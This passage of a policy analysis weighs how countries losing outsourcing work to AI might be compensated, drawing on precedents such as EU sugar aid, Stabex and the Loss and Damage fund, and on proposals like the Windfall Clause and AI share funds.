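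The draft was much more precise about how to spend the money. Half would go to the governments of developing countries and countries in economic transition. Of that half, 70% would depend on a biodiversity index, 20% would be split equally among the countries, and 10% would favour lower-income countries. The other half would support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Such a formula is useful, but contributors have given almost no money.

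### Payment in return for access

A World Health Organization agreement on pandemic flu has done better than the Cali Fund. Under the 2011 agreement, an international network of laboratories gives vaccine makers samples of flu viruses, and the companies that use the network together contribute about $28 million a year towards preparing for pandemics. The sum is small, but companies have a clear reason to pay: they need the network.

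Even this arrangement is vulnerable, because a company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may no longer need the sample. Genetic databases that are free to everyone have this problem from the start.

A frontier lab can control access more easily than a genetic database can, because customers usually reach its best models through the lab's own service. The lab can measure their use, bill them and cut them off, and a government could use the lab's usage records to collect a levy. Open-weight models are much more like genetic sequences, because once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can easily measure how much work it does. A levy on the labs alone would give some customers a reason to switch to open-weight models, so a high levy could raise less than its rate suggests.

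AI companies also depend on physical assets. Data centres can't move once built, and they need chips that only a few manufacturers can make. These assets are easier to tax than a model, but the taxing rights mostly belong to the countries that host the data centres and chipmakers. As with Alaska's oil, a claimant country would get no share unless one of those governments agreed to it.

### What the Cali Fund could charge AI companies

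The Cali Fund's list of industries already includes AI services related to genetic data, so a lab that sells a protein-design model could be among the companies that should contribute.

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If it counted as a user of genetic data, a contribution of 0.1% of revenue would be $68 million. A contribution based on profit would be zero, because the company made an operating loss that quarter. If, hypothetically, 2% of its sales involved genetic data and only those sales counted, the revenue-based contribution would be $1.4 million. Before the final days in Yerevan, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers in its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* whether companies should be able to count only the products that use the data. The president's draft left this question for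 further study before the 2028 summit.

A general AI levy would have less trouble with this question because every sale of an AI service would count. The amount it raised would depend heavily on the rate. On Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, the Cali rate of 0.1% would raise $27 million. Article 82's highest rate of 7% would raise $1.9 billion, a heavy charge for companies that are making losses.

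### Where the comparison with genetic data fails

A country that asks for money from genetic data can show that the organism lived on its territory and cite a treaty that recognises its rights over that organism. No equivalent treaty gives the Philippines rights over recordings of Filipino call-centre agents. Even if one did, a country could lose all its call centres and receive nothing because no lab had used its recordings.

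A drugmaker may eventually benefit from paying into the Cali Fund, because the money is supposed to protect the forests and species from which future genetic data will come. The lab or the client would get no comparable benefit from paying displaced call-centre workers, so the payment would have to be legally required or bring the payer something else it wanted.

An AI fund would need cooperation from fewer companies than a fund for genetic data. Many industries use genetic data, and a cosmetics company can reasonably complain that thousands of others aren't paying. But a few labs, cloud companies and chipmakers receive most of the revenue from frontier AI. The United States could impose the same levy on all of its companies at once, so none could object that its American competitors pay nothing, though Chinese competitors would still be outside the levy.

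Claimant countries would still need something to offer in return. Countries with broad continental shelves accepted article 82 because it came with rights to minerals, and Australia needed a settled border. A group of claimant countries might offer AI companies clear permission to train on public archives and recordings, or promise not to impose separate digital services taxes. One country alone would have little to bargain with, because a lab can usually find similar data elsewhere. A group that included India could also offer, or withhold, access to a very large market.

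## Learning from trade compensation and aid

Governments have sometimes compensated other countries for lost export income even when they owned no asset in common. The closest precedent for AI displacement is the European Union's payments to sugar-exporting countries after it cut its sugar price in 2006. The EU promised to cover about half of the expected loss and paid much of that money years late, often to people who had not lost income.

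### The EU's payments for sugar

Under the 1975 Sugar Protocol, the EU bought fixed quantities of sugar from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries at guaranteed prices, usually above the world price. The EU cut its reference price for sugar by 36% between 2006 and 2009, after the World Trade Organization ruled against its export subsidies. The 18 exporting countries faced losses of €2.5 billion over ten years, according to *Trade, aid and rural development* (Richardson, 2012).

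The EU described its payments as assistance rather than compensation. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 266/2006* (2006) presents them as help in adapting to new market conditions, and the European Commission (2010) said they arose from its commitment to reduce poverty under an existing partnership agreement with these countries. Richardson adds the political reason that the money helped secure the exporters' acquiescence.

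The programme started with €40 million in 2006 and totalled €1,284 million by 2013. The EU divided the money according to each country's needs, particularly the effect of the price cut and the importance of sugar to the economy. It used data from before 2004, so no government could raise its share by growing more sugar. Each country had about ten weeks to submit a strategy for making its sugar industry competitive, developing other industries or dealing with the social effects.

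The EU treated its own producers better. They had a €6.2 billion restructuring fund, financed by an industry levy, according to Agence Europe's *Court critical of sugar reform outcome* (2010). Beet growers also received direct payments.

Food manufacturers were among the main winners, much like the American client that replaces a call centre with AI. Processed foods account for over two-thirds of EU sugar consumption, and the European Court of Auditors cited research suggesting that manufacturers would keep most of the saving as profit. Yet the EU paid exporting countries from its development budget, without charging the manufacturers.

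### What happened in Swaziland

Swaziland, now called Eswatini, expected to lose €23 million a year. The EU initially allocated it €134 million, enough to cover almost six years of losses, but had spent only 10% of the money after five years. The country forfeited €11.1 million because officials did not commit it to projects in time.

The sugar industry blamed the EU's procedures for the delays. The EU's local office replied that roads take years to plan and that the industry could not use the money any faster. The office also could not pay the money straight into the national budget, because it did not consider the government transparent enough. It had hired one extra person to manage an aid budget that had tripled.

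Swaziland's strategy promised help for indebted growers and laid-off workers, but Richardson found that neither group got much. By the end of 2010, almost half of the money was committed to roads. Another €11.3 million covered 70% of the start-up costs of new sugar farms, which subsistence farmers formed by pooling their land. Most existing farm groups had borrowed all the money they needed, typically at interest rates of 16–22%. Their association could not collect a €3.8 million grant without putting up €1 million as collateral. "Why is it a grant if it requires a finance guarantee?" its director asked. Meanwhile, the sugar mills cut jobs and the health care and schooling they had provided.

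A later evaluation was far more positive. In *Final Evaluation*, McCarthy and Mhlanga-Ndlovu (2021) reviewed about €83 million of projects that the EU budgeted for in 2009–2011, the last of which ran until the end of 2021. They concluded that most small growers would probably have failed without the roads, irrigation and training. However, they surveyed only growers still in business, and some of their interviewees had worked on the programme. Their findings are good evidence that the projects helped the surviving farms, but provide little evidence about the workers who lost their jobs when the price fell.

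### Why Mauritius did better

The EU allocated about €288 million to Mauritius, although people in its sugar industry had hoped for €700 million. The EU paid most of the money directly into the national budget as the government met agreed targets (Apiko and Woolfrey, 2021, *EU support to economic reform in Mauritius*).

One target of the aid was a voluntary retirement scheme for sugar workers, open to women from age 45 and men from 50. It compensated people who lost their jobs with cash and a plot of land that already had services such as roads. The government planned for about 6,000 workers, but 8,493 took part, and the expected cost rose from €47 million to €97 million.

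Mauritius had been running similar schemes since 1997, so it already had a plan, legislation and an industry used to working with the government. Few claimant countries have anything like this for call-centre workers. Countries with less administrative capacity have found EU money hard to use. Goodison (2011) reported in *Agricultural adjustment programmes* that governments in the Windward Islands, where the EU supported banana growers, had received only 16.5% of their 1999–2005 allocations by December 2004.

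The payments also did not stop the EU from changing its sugar rules again. It later decided to abolish its internal production quotas in 2017, which threatened to lower the price further. The exporters' trade ministers protested that this would erode the value of their access to the European market, according to Agence Europe's *ACP deeply disappointed by sugar quota abolition in 2017*.

### Stabex and the IMF's loans

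An older European scheme, Stabex, ran from 1975 to 2000 and paid countries when their earnings from farm exports fell. Under its first rules, a crop normally had to provide at least 7.5% of a country's export earnings, and earnings from selling it to Europe had to be at least 7.5% below the average of the previous four years. Both thresholds were 2.5% for the poorest countries. If a country's cocoa earnings averaged €100 million and then fell to €80 million, it could claim €20 million. It did not have to show who had caused the fall, though the EU could refuse to pay if the country's own trade policy was responsible.

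Stabex had two serious weaknesses. When many prices fell together, its budget ran short, and for 1980 it paid only about half of the valid claims. It also paid the money to governments, and an evaluation for the European Commission (2012) found that they very rarely used it to compensate farmers, instead spending it on things like crop research and projects to make farming more competitive.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offered loans for the same purpose from 1963. Its Compensatory Financing Facility measured the shortfall in a country's exports in a bad year against a five-year average centred on that year, including forecasts for the next two. A country qualified only if the shortfall was temporary and largely beyond its control. A loan suits a country whose coffee price will recover, because the higher export earnings help to repay it. A country that permanently lost call-centre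 contracts to AI would be left with lower exports and a debt. The IMF abolished the facility in 2009, after countries had hardly used it for years.

### The end of textile quotas

Textile exporters got much less help than sugar exporters. For decades, rich countries set quotas on clothing imports from each supplier, which held back China and left room for smaller exporters such as Bangladesh, Lesotho and Mauritius. In 1994, governments agreed to phase out the quotas by January 2005.

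No fund compensated the countries that lost their protected share of the market. The IMF made it easier for some of them to borrow, and the United States and the EU temporarily reimposed limits on some Chinese imports, mainly to protect their own producers.

Mauritius lost its sugar and clothing preferences at about the same time, but only the sugar loss brought a dedicated payment. This is probably because the EU itself had guaranteed the sugar price and then cut it, whereas all WTO members, including the exporters, had agreed to end the clothing quotas and had ten years to prepare. The size of the loss cannot explain the difference, because clothing was also a major export. Textile workers in Mauritius did benefit indirectly from a general retraining programme that the EU supported and that was open to them.

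### Schemes for a country's own workers

Rich countries have been more willing to compensate their own workers than workers abroad. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to pay for retraining and extended income support for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. After 2009 it also covered service workers, including call-centre staff whose work had moved abroad. Congress let the programme's authority lapse on 1 July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers.

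The EU's globalisation fund, which started in 2007, helps to pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs. Its current rules, which run until the end of 2027, generally require at least 200 job losses and explicitly include losses caused by automation. If a call centre in Lisbon replaced 200 people with AI, Portugal could apply for help, but the Philippines could not if the same happened in Manila, even if the call centre's client were European.

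Trade compensation schemes show that governments can identify displaced workers and pay them without blaming any company. But the workers these schemes pay can vote in the country that provides the money, and the American scheme still lapsed.

### Shrinking aid and the Loss and Damage fund

A claimant country could ask for aid instead, but aid budgets are shrinking. Official aid from the OECD's main donor countries fell 7.1% after inflation in 2024, to $212.1 billion, and the OECD projected a further fall of 9–17% for 2025. At the UN climate summit in November 2026, new pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, reached only $50.2 million. The United States, Britain, Canada and France were among the countries that pledged nothing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*.

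Countries may also have to repay aid. Loans make up almost 89% of the Philippines' $1.96 billion portfolio of climate and disaster projects, according to Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31*.

The Loss and Damage fund is the most ambitious recent attempt to pay countries for harm that others largely caused. Governments agreed in 2022 to create it for developing countries that are particularly vulnerable to climate change. Pledges totaled $817 million in March 2026, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), and only $16 million of that was pledged in 2025. Most of the figures below come from Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), and the last row comes from ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026).

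| The fund in July 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requests from countries | $2.8 billion |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | $197 million |
| Signed contributions not yet received | $128 million |
| Money available | $474 million |
| Share of that set aside for the first projects | $342 million |
| Payments to affected communities | $0 |

The money set aside would cover about 12% of the requests. The fund has been slow partly because it had to choose a host, hire staff and write its rules. It planned to make its first grants, of $5–20 million each, in mid-2026. Its larger problem is that most of its money is one-off. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that the start-up phase could use up most of the fund's resources, and its first regular fundraising round will begin in 2027 at the earliest. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing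 divide over finance*, reports that developed and developing countries were still divided over finance at the November summit.

### Why the fund avoids the word "liability"

Rich countries feared that if they accepted legal responsibility for climate damage, they would face claims without a clear limit. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they put the new fund on the agenda only with a note that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. The UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* summarises the fund's purpose under its founding decisions as "assisting" vulnerable countries.

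This wording made the fund possible, but it lets each donor decide how much to give. The dispute continued in July 2026, when the fund's board argued over whether to "encourage" or "urge" new contributions. Developing countries got "urge", the stronger verb, but developed countries blocked a pledging event for that year.

A Philippine negotiator who asked the United States for compensation would probably meet the same resistance. Her legal case would also be weaker than the one for climate damage. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may have to pay compensation for breaching its climate obligations if the link between the breach and the harm is sufficiently direct. No comparable treaty obliges a country to stop its companies from replacing foreign workers with AI. The negotiator may therefore do better to ask for "adjustment support", whether or not she thinks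 the harm creates a moral claim to compensation.

A scheme can commit large sums while avoiding liability. The EU's sugar scheme and the Loss and Damage fund both avoided liability, but the EU set aside €1,284 million for 18 countries, more than the fund has raised for the whole developing world.

### What made payment more likely

The sugar programme had four features that help to explain the difference. A few cases cannot prove which of them mattered most.

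| | Sugar | Textile quotas | Loss and Damage fund | AI displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable policy decision | The EU's price cut | A joint decision by WTO members | None | None, only many private purchases |
| Existing treaty tie | A price guarantee and an aid agreement | WTO membership | Climate treaties | Trade and tax treaties with no duty to compensate |
| Number of recipients | 18 | No scheme | Potentially more than 100 | Possibly few, but India is very large |
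| Time limit | 2013 | No scheme | None | None |

AI displacement lacks the first two. No government decided that the American client should stop buying from Manila, and no treaty guaranteed the contract. The nearest equivalent to the EU's price cut would be an American law against offshoring, such as the proposed tax on payments to foreign call centres. A country that lost work because of that law could identify the government responsible and the date of its decision. It would have a better precedent for that claim than for one about AI, though it would still lack the treaty tie.

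Negotiators could create the other two features by limiting a scheme to countries that depend heavily on outsourcing and ending it after ten years. Such a scheme would probably include the Philippines and might exclude India. Capping the total cost would also address the fear of endless claims.

### Insurance against a fall in exports

Insurance would avoid the question of fault. A fund could use a rule like Stabex's and pay whenever a country's outsourcing exports fell far enough below their recent average. The Caribbean's catastrophe insurance facility similarly pays governments according to the measured strength of a storm or earthquake. Nobody has to inspect the damage first, and the money usually arrives within two weeks. A fund for outsourcing could pay much sooner than the sugar programme did.

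Suppose a country's outsourcing exports rise from $20 billion to $21 billion, $22 billion and $23 billion, then drop to $19 billion and stay there. The fund pays if exports are at least 7.5% below the average of the previous four years. It replaces only the lost taxes, which on the earlier assumptions are 15% of wages, or 6.6% of exports.

| Year after the drop | Exports | Average of previous four years | Shortfall | Payment |
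|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19 billion | $21.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $165 million |
| 2 | $19 billion | $21.25 billion | $2.25 billion | $149 million |
| 3 | $19 billion | $20.75 billion | $1.75 billion | $116 million |
| 4 | $19 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

The country receives about $429 million over three years. The payments then stop automatically because the average has caught up with the lower exports. They give the government time to adjust but do not permanently replace the lost income.

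The rule does not require anyone to estimate how many jobs would exist without AI, but a country whose exports still grow, only more slowly, gets nothing. The imaginary country that was missing 40,000 jobs while its workforce still grew would receive no payment, and neither would the Philippines today. A fund could compare export growth with the expected rate instead, but the two sides would then argue again about that rate.

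A scheme that requires no payment today can more easily win over sceptics. People who doubt that AI will cause large-scale displacement should expect the insurance to cost little, while people who expect it should value the protection highly. Both groups can therefore agree on a rule even if they disagree about how much displacement AI will cause.

The fund would also pay for some falls in exports unrelated to AI, for example if clients moved work from the Philippines to India. Contributors might object, but separating the causes would bring back the delays and disputes that insurance is meant to avoid. The fund would need to exclude falls that a government caused itself, as Stabex did, and check reported exports against import records in the customers' countries.

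Simultaneous claims, which undermined Stabex, would be a greater danger here. A better AI model could reduce demand for call centres in every country at once, whereas hurricanes rarely hit every island in the same year. The fund would need large reserves or a cap on total payments, and with a cap it might pay only part of each claim when countries needed the money most.

Someone also has to pay the premiums. If a fall like the one in the table had a 5% chance of happening each year, the country's fair premium would be about $21 million a year, before administration and reserves. A country that paid this itself would be protected against a sudden fall but would receive none of the gains from AI. It would receive a share only if AI companies, their customers or the governments that tax them paid the premium.

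## Judging proposals for an international AI dividend

An insurance fund for exporting countries would need someone to pay its premiums, and AI companies are the obvious candidates. OpenAI and several American politicians have proposed an AI dividend, a recurring payment funded by AI profits, revenue or shareholdings that would go to people or governments. But nearly all of their plans would pay only Americans. The few that would pay people abroad depend on profits far above what any lab earns, or on companies volunteering to pay.

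### What a worldwide dividend would cost

A fund that paid out $100 billion a year could give each of the world's 8.3 billion people about $12. The Filipino agent who loses about $3,500 a year by moving to lower-paid work would get only that amount. The Philippines as a whole would get about $1.4 billion a year, roughly the export revenue from 70,000 contact-centre jobs. If the fund paid only the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get $125 a year, or about 34 cents a day. That would help someone with a very low income, but it would not replace a lost job.

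The leading labs could not pay $100 billion now. Anthropic and OpenAI are both running operating losses, and that sum is 93% of their combined annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It is only about a third of NVIDIA's annual operating income, so the AI industry as a whole could afford it, but most of the proposals are aimed at the labs.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal for a worldwide payment. An AI company would sign a contract promising to donate part of its profits if they became extremely large. At the proposal's illustrative rates, the company would donate none of its pre-tax profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any profit above that.

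Suppose a company earns $1.5 trillion in a year when world output is $120 trillion, a round figure close to its current level.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $300 billion | 20% | $60 billion |
| Total: $1,500 billion | 4.7% on average | $70.8 billion |

The payment would be about $8.50 per person worldwide, and the company would keep more than 95% of its profit. The company would owe $100 billion only if it earned about $1.65 trillion, more than five times what NVIDIA earns now.

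The payment would be much smaller if several companies shared the profit. Five companies earning $300 billion each would owe only $9 billion in total, because none would reach the 20% rate. Economic growth would also reduce the payment. If AI helped raise world output to $200 trillion, the company earning $1.5 trillion would owe $13 billion. The clause would therefore raise large sums only if one company captured a very large share of the world's income.

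When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, Saudi Aramco was the only company profitable enough to owe anything under it. NVIDIA would now owe about $1.9 billion a year if it signed, or 23 cents for each person in the world. An AI lab would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion.

The proposal appealed to companies mainly because signing would cost little while huge profits were unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and therefore of owing $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. But a company that now saw a 10% chance of owing the same amount from 2036 would face an expected cost of about $170 billion, more than the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its November 2026 share offering and a private sale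 alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The higher cost also weakens the legal argument for the clause. American directors must act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues thought courts would accept the clause because its expected cost was low and it could bring goodwill, better recruitment and less political risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have somewhat more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good.

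If a company signed the contract and then didn't pay, the organisation distributing the money could sue it. A claimant country could probably sue only if the contract gave it that right. O'Keefe and colleagues would include subsidiaries in the contract so that a company could not avoid paying by moving its profits between them.

Unlike most taxes, the clause could easily pay people abroad. In an earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the clause needs the agreement of individual companies rather than a political majority. They also suggested excusing companies from some payments if the clause and taxes together became too heavy. That could cost people abroad money, because if Congress taxed AI profits to pay Americans, a company could reduce its payments to everyone else.

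Another objection is about who would control the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers by giving them more power than ordinary corporate governance does. If so, the clause could make the race between labs more dangerous.

### Shares instead of promised profits

The Windfall Trust, which studies how to share AI wealth, has explored a "global dividend" of recurring payments to individuals. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, argues in *The Missing Institution* that everyone has a claim because AI relies on public data and accumulated human knowledge. The payments would start in the poorest communities and expand as funding grew.

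Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably insufficient. Companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits, and can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. A voluntary promise may also not last. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2019 cap on investor returns as a precedent, but OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

An international fund could instead own shares in AI companies. The shares would give it a legal claim on the companies' future value, and it could sell them for cash before the companies made a profit. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need about $2 trillion of shares to distribute $100 billion annually. Yelizarova warns that it would also have to get its shares early and guess which companies will profit. A fund that held shares only in AI labs would have missed most of the recent profits, which went to chipmakers.

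Anthropic has come closest to funding such a scheme. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) estimated the initial stake at around $70 billion, which implies the company is worth about $1.4 trillion. If that were the baseline and the value rose 50%, a 7% stake would be worth about $147 billion.

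The fund could pay people abroad. Anthropic mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address. Spending 5% of $70 billion each year would provide $3.5 billion. That is far too little for a worldwide dividend, at 42 cents per person, but it could make a great difference to workers who lose their jobs. It could pay $3,500 a year to a million displaced call-centre workers, more than half of the Philippine industry's workforce.

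But nothing obliges Anthropic to spend the money this way. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns, as AFP noted. As of October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Experts interviewed for Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it is benefiting society.

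The fund would also probably have to sell shares to raise cash, because Anthropic is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. The company is likely to burn billions of dollars in its first years after going public, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). It also has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

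A firmer arrangement would give people abroad a legal right to be paid. Yelizarova cites the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund financed by casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, whereas Alaska's legislature can reduce the state's dividend when money is short.

### Charging the companies that use AI

Yelizarova also suggests collecting money from large companies that replace many of their workers with AI. The labs would require these companies to pay into a global fund in return for access to advanced models. This is the only proposal here that targets what the American client saves.

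In the invented contract, compensating the 30 Filipino workers would cost about $106,000 a year, or 24% of the client's saving. The lab doesn't know how much the client saves, so it would find it easier to add a surcharge to the $150,000 fee, which would have to be about 71%. The client would still keep most of its saving, so it might well accept the surcharge if every supplier imposed it.

The 30 workers were employees of the Manila centre, so a levy on companies that cut their own workforce would miss them. The definition of a replaced worker would also have to cover contractors, including those abroad.

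The larger problem is that a lab charging 71% more than its rivals would lose customers. If the labs agreed on the same charge, they could face questions under competition law, and clients could still switch to open-weight models. A government could require the levy, but the American government would have little reason to send the money to the Philippines.

### American taxes on AI use

Wossnig reviews taxes on AI use that several Americans proposed in 2026. Many are "token taxes". A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces, and many AI suppliers charge by the token.

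The businessman Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax on each token. Mallory McMorrow proposed a token tax in her Michigan Senate campaign to pay for a fund for American workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token fees, reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

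A fixed tax per token would soon become unworkable. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1, or 10%. Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, says prices have fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. After a year at that rate, the tokens would cost five cents and the $1 tax would be 20 times the price. Suppliers could also reduce the tax by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, without changing the service.

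A tax on revenue avoids these problems. At their third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would pay about $3.2 billion a year under a 3% tax, even while making losses. But if either kind of tax applies only to American suppliers, it gives customers a reason to use foreign models.

None of these plans sets money aside for workers abroad. In the hypothetical contract, Weinberg's surcharge would raise $15,000 a year from an AI system that replaced 30 Filipino workers, and the money would go to displaced Americans. A claimant country could tax AI use by its own residents, but the tax would have the same limits as a digital services tax.

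### American wealth funds

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their market value in shares each year to a public fund that would pay all American citizens. At a value of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would owe $35 billion in shares a year, far more than any of the taxes on its profits or revenue would raise.

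OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Alex Bores proposed an AI dividend in his congressional campaign as insurance for workers who lose their jobs. President Trump has suggested that Americans receive a share of AI wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *The Billionaire Tax Backfire?* (2026). Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one share of SpaceX, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

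Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, the most ambitious, would tax the largest AI companies in newly issued shares until the public owned half of each company, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to the LPE Project. Paying out 5% of that a year would provide $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Sending a tenth of the payout abroad would provide about $44 a year for each of the world's 800 million poorest people.

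As designed, the Sanders plan could make some foreigners poorer. Issuing enough new shares to give the public half of a company halves every existing owner's stake. Foreign pension funds and governments that own shares in the affected companies would lose money, while the dividends would go to Americans.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may support a national fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it, which could make American officials even less willing to let other countries tax it.

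### Computing access and the UN fund

Benefit sharing can take forms other than cash. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) also consider sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and data, and widening access to finished systems.

Free access could help the Manila centre compete. If the client buys AI directly, it spends $550,000 a year on the AI and the centre's remaining work. If the lab gave the centre the same AI free, the centre could charge the client $550,000 for all the work. The centre would then earn $150,000 more than if the client bought the AI, recovering a quarter of the lost exports, but the 30 jobs would still disappear. The lab would spend $120,000 to provide the service and lose a paying customer.

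A lab has little reason to be so generous to a business that could pay. Free access for schools, clinics and public researchers seems more likely, and it would help the Malawian farmer's children more than the Filipino agent. Dennis and colleagues note that leading chatbots are already available in most countries, so some benefit sharing may be unnecessary. Access to more powerful systems could spread dangerous capabilities, and a donor could pressure a country that relied on its computing.

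In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a global fund for AI capacity, meaning the computing, data and skills that countries need to use and develop AI. Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026. Contributions would be voluntary, as they are for the Cali Fund, which is nearly empty. $3 billion would cover less than two and a half months of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for access to computing clusters. The fund could still pay for a lot of training and for smaller systems, but it would not send cash to displaced workers.

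| Proposal | Where the money comes from | When it could start | Who could enforce it | Would it pay people abroad? | Why the payer might agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Very large profits | Now for NVIDIA, much later for labs | The fund that signs the contract | Yes | Goodwill and less political risk |
| International share fund | Shares in AI companies | When companies hand over shares | The fund, as a shareholder | Yes | Permission to train on copyrighted work |
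| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shares | When Anthropic chooses | Anthropic's board | Possibly | Its stated mission and public trust |
| Levy on AI users | Companies that replace workers | When labs agree on terms | The labs | Yes | They need the AI |
| American taxes on AI use | Suppliers' sales | When Congress passes a law | The US government | No | The law requires it |
| American wealth funds | Shares in AI companies | When Congress passes a law | The US government | No | The law requires it, or a wish for protection |
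| Computing access | Labs, cloud companies and governments | Now | The provider | Yes, but not in cash | New customers and alliances |
| UN fund | Voluntary contributions | When donors pay | Nobody | Yes, but not in cash | Development aims and influence |

### Why a company or government might pay

Altruism may be a real motive, as Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But it gives countries seeking a dividend little security, because a donor who wants to do the most good would probably help a farmer in Malawi before a call-center agent in the Philippines.

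Companies may also pay to make their wealth seem legitimate. Yelizarova proposes a bargain in which labs get broad exemptions from copyright law and society gets an income in return. Labs want these exemptions, but countries with large markets or a lot of copyrighted work have most of the bargaining power. India has a large market, but a small claimant country may have neither.

Fear of unrest or expropriation is a stronger motive for sharing profits when the company has something to lose in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a payment for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he did not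 want to draw attention to the profits. By contrast, an AI lab that replaces Manila's call centres may own nothing in the Philippines that the government could seize.

Governments have strategic reasons to share. According to Dennis and colleagues, access to AI could reward countries that follow safety rules, help to enforce export controls or strengthen alliances. Trump administration officials have emphasised spreading American AI to counter rivals' influence. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also combines sharing AI's economic gains and technology with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

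The Philippines is in a good position to use this argument because it is a treaty ally of the United States. It might get cheap computing or training in return for closer cooperation. But a donor with strategic aims would reward the most useful countries, whether or not they had lost any jobs, and could stop giving when its aims changed. It would probably also prefer to give American technology rather than cash, because the technology creates customers for American companies.

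The Windfall Trust may help develop better options. OpenAI is supporting its plan for working groups on AI economic policy, including one on international coordination. So far this support is for research and does not commit OpenAI to making payments abroad.

### What surveys show about public support

Voters in rich countries seem more willing to share money with the rest of the world than their governments' policies suggest. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, analysed a survey of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. They found majority support, even in rich countries, for a global tax on the wealthiest people to help fund poor countries.

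They then surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a plan in which a worldwide limit on carbon emissions would raise money from polluters and pay every adult about $30 a month. They told respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money. Three-quarters of Europeans and more than half of Americans still supported the plan.

People may say they support a generous policy because it makes them look good. To check for this, the researchers used a list experiment. They gave respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Only some respondents' lists included the global plan, so the difference in the average number supported between the two groups showed how popular the plan was without anyone revealing their opinion of it. The researchers found no evidence that people had overstated their support.

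The survey didn't ask about AI, and people may feel differently about profits than about pollution. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about AI wealth. About 46% said people should share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data used in training. In Europe, slightly more people chose compensation for lost jobs than shared knowledge.

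In the same survey, 64% of respondents said a global AI fund should start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. This result is bad news for claimant countries, but the sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited people online and 67% were under 35. The survey also provides little evidence about whether voters in the countries that would pay agree.

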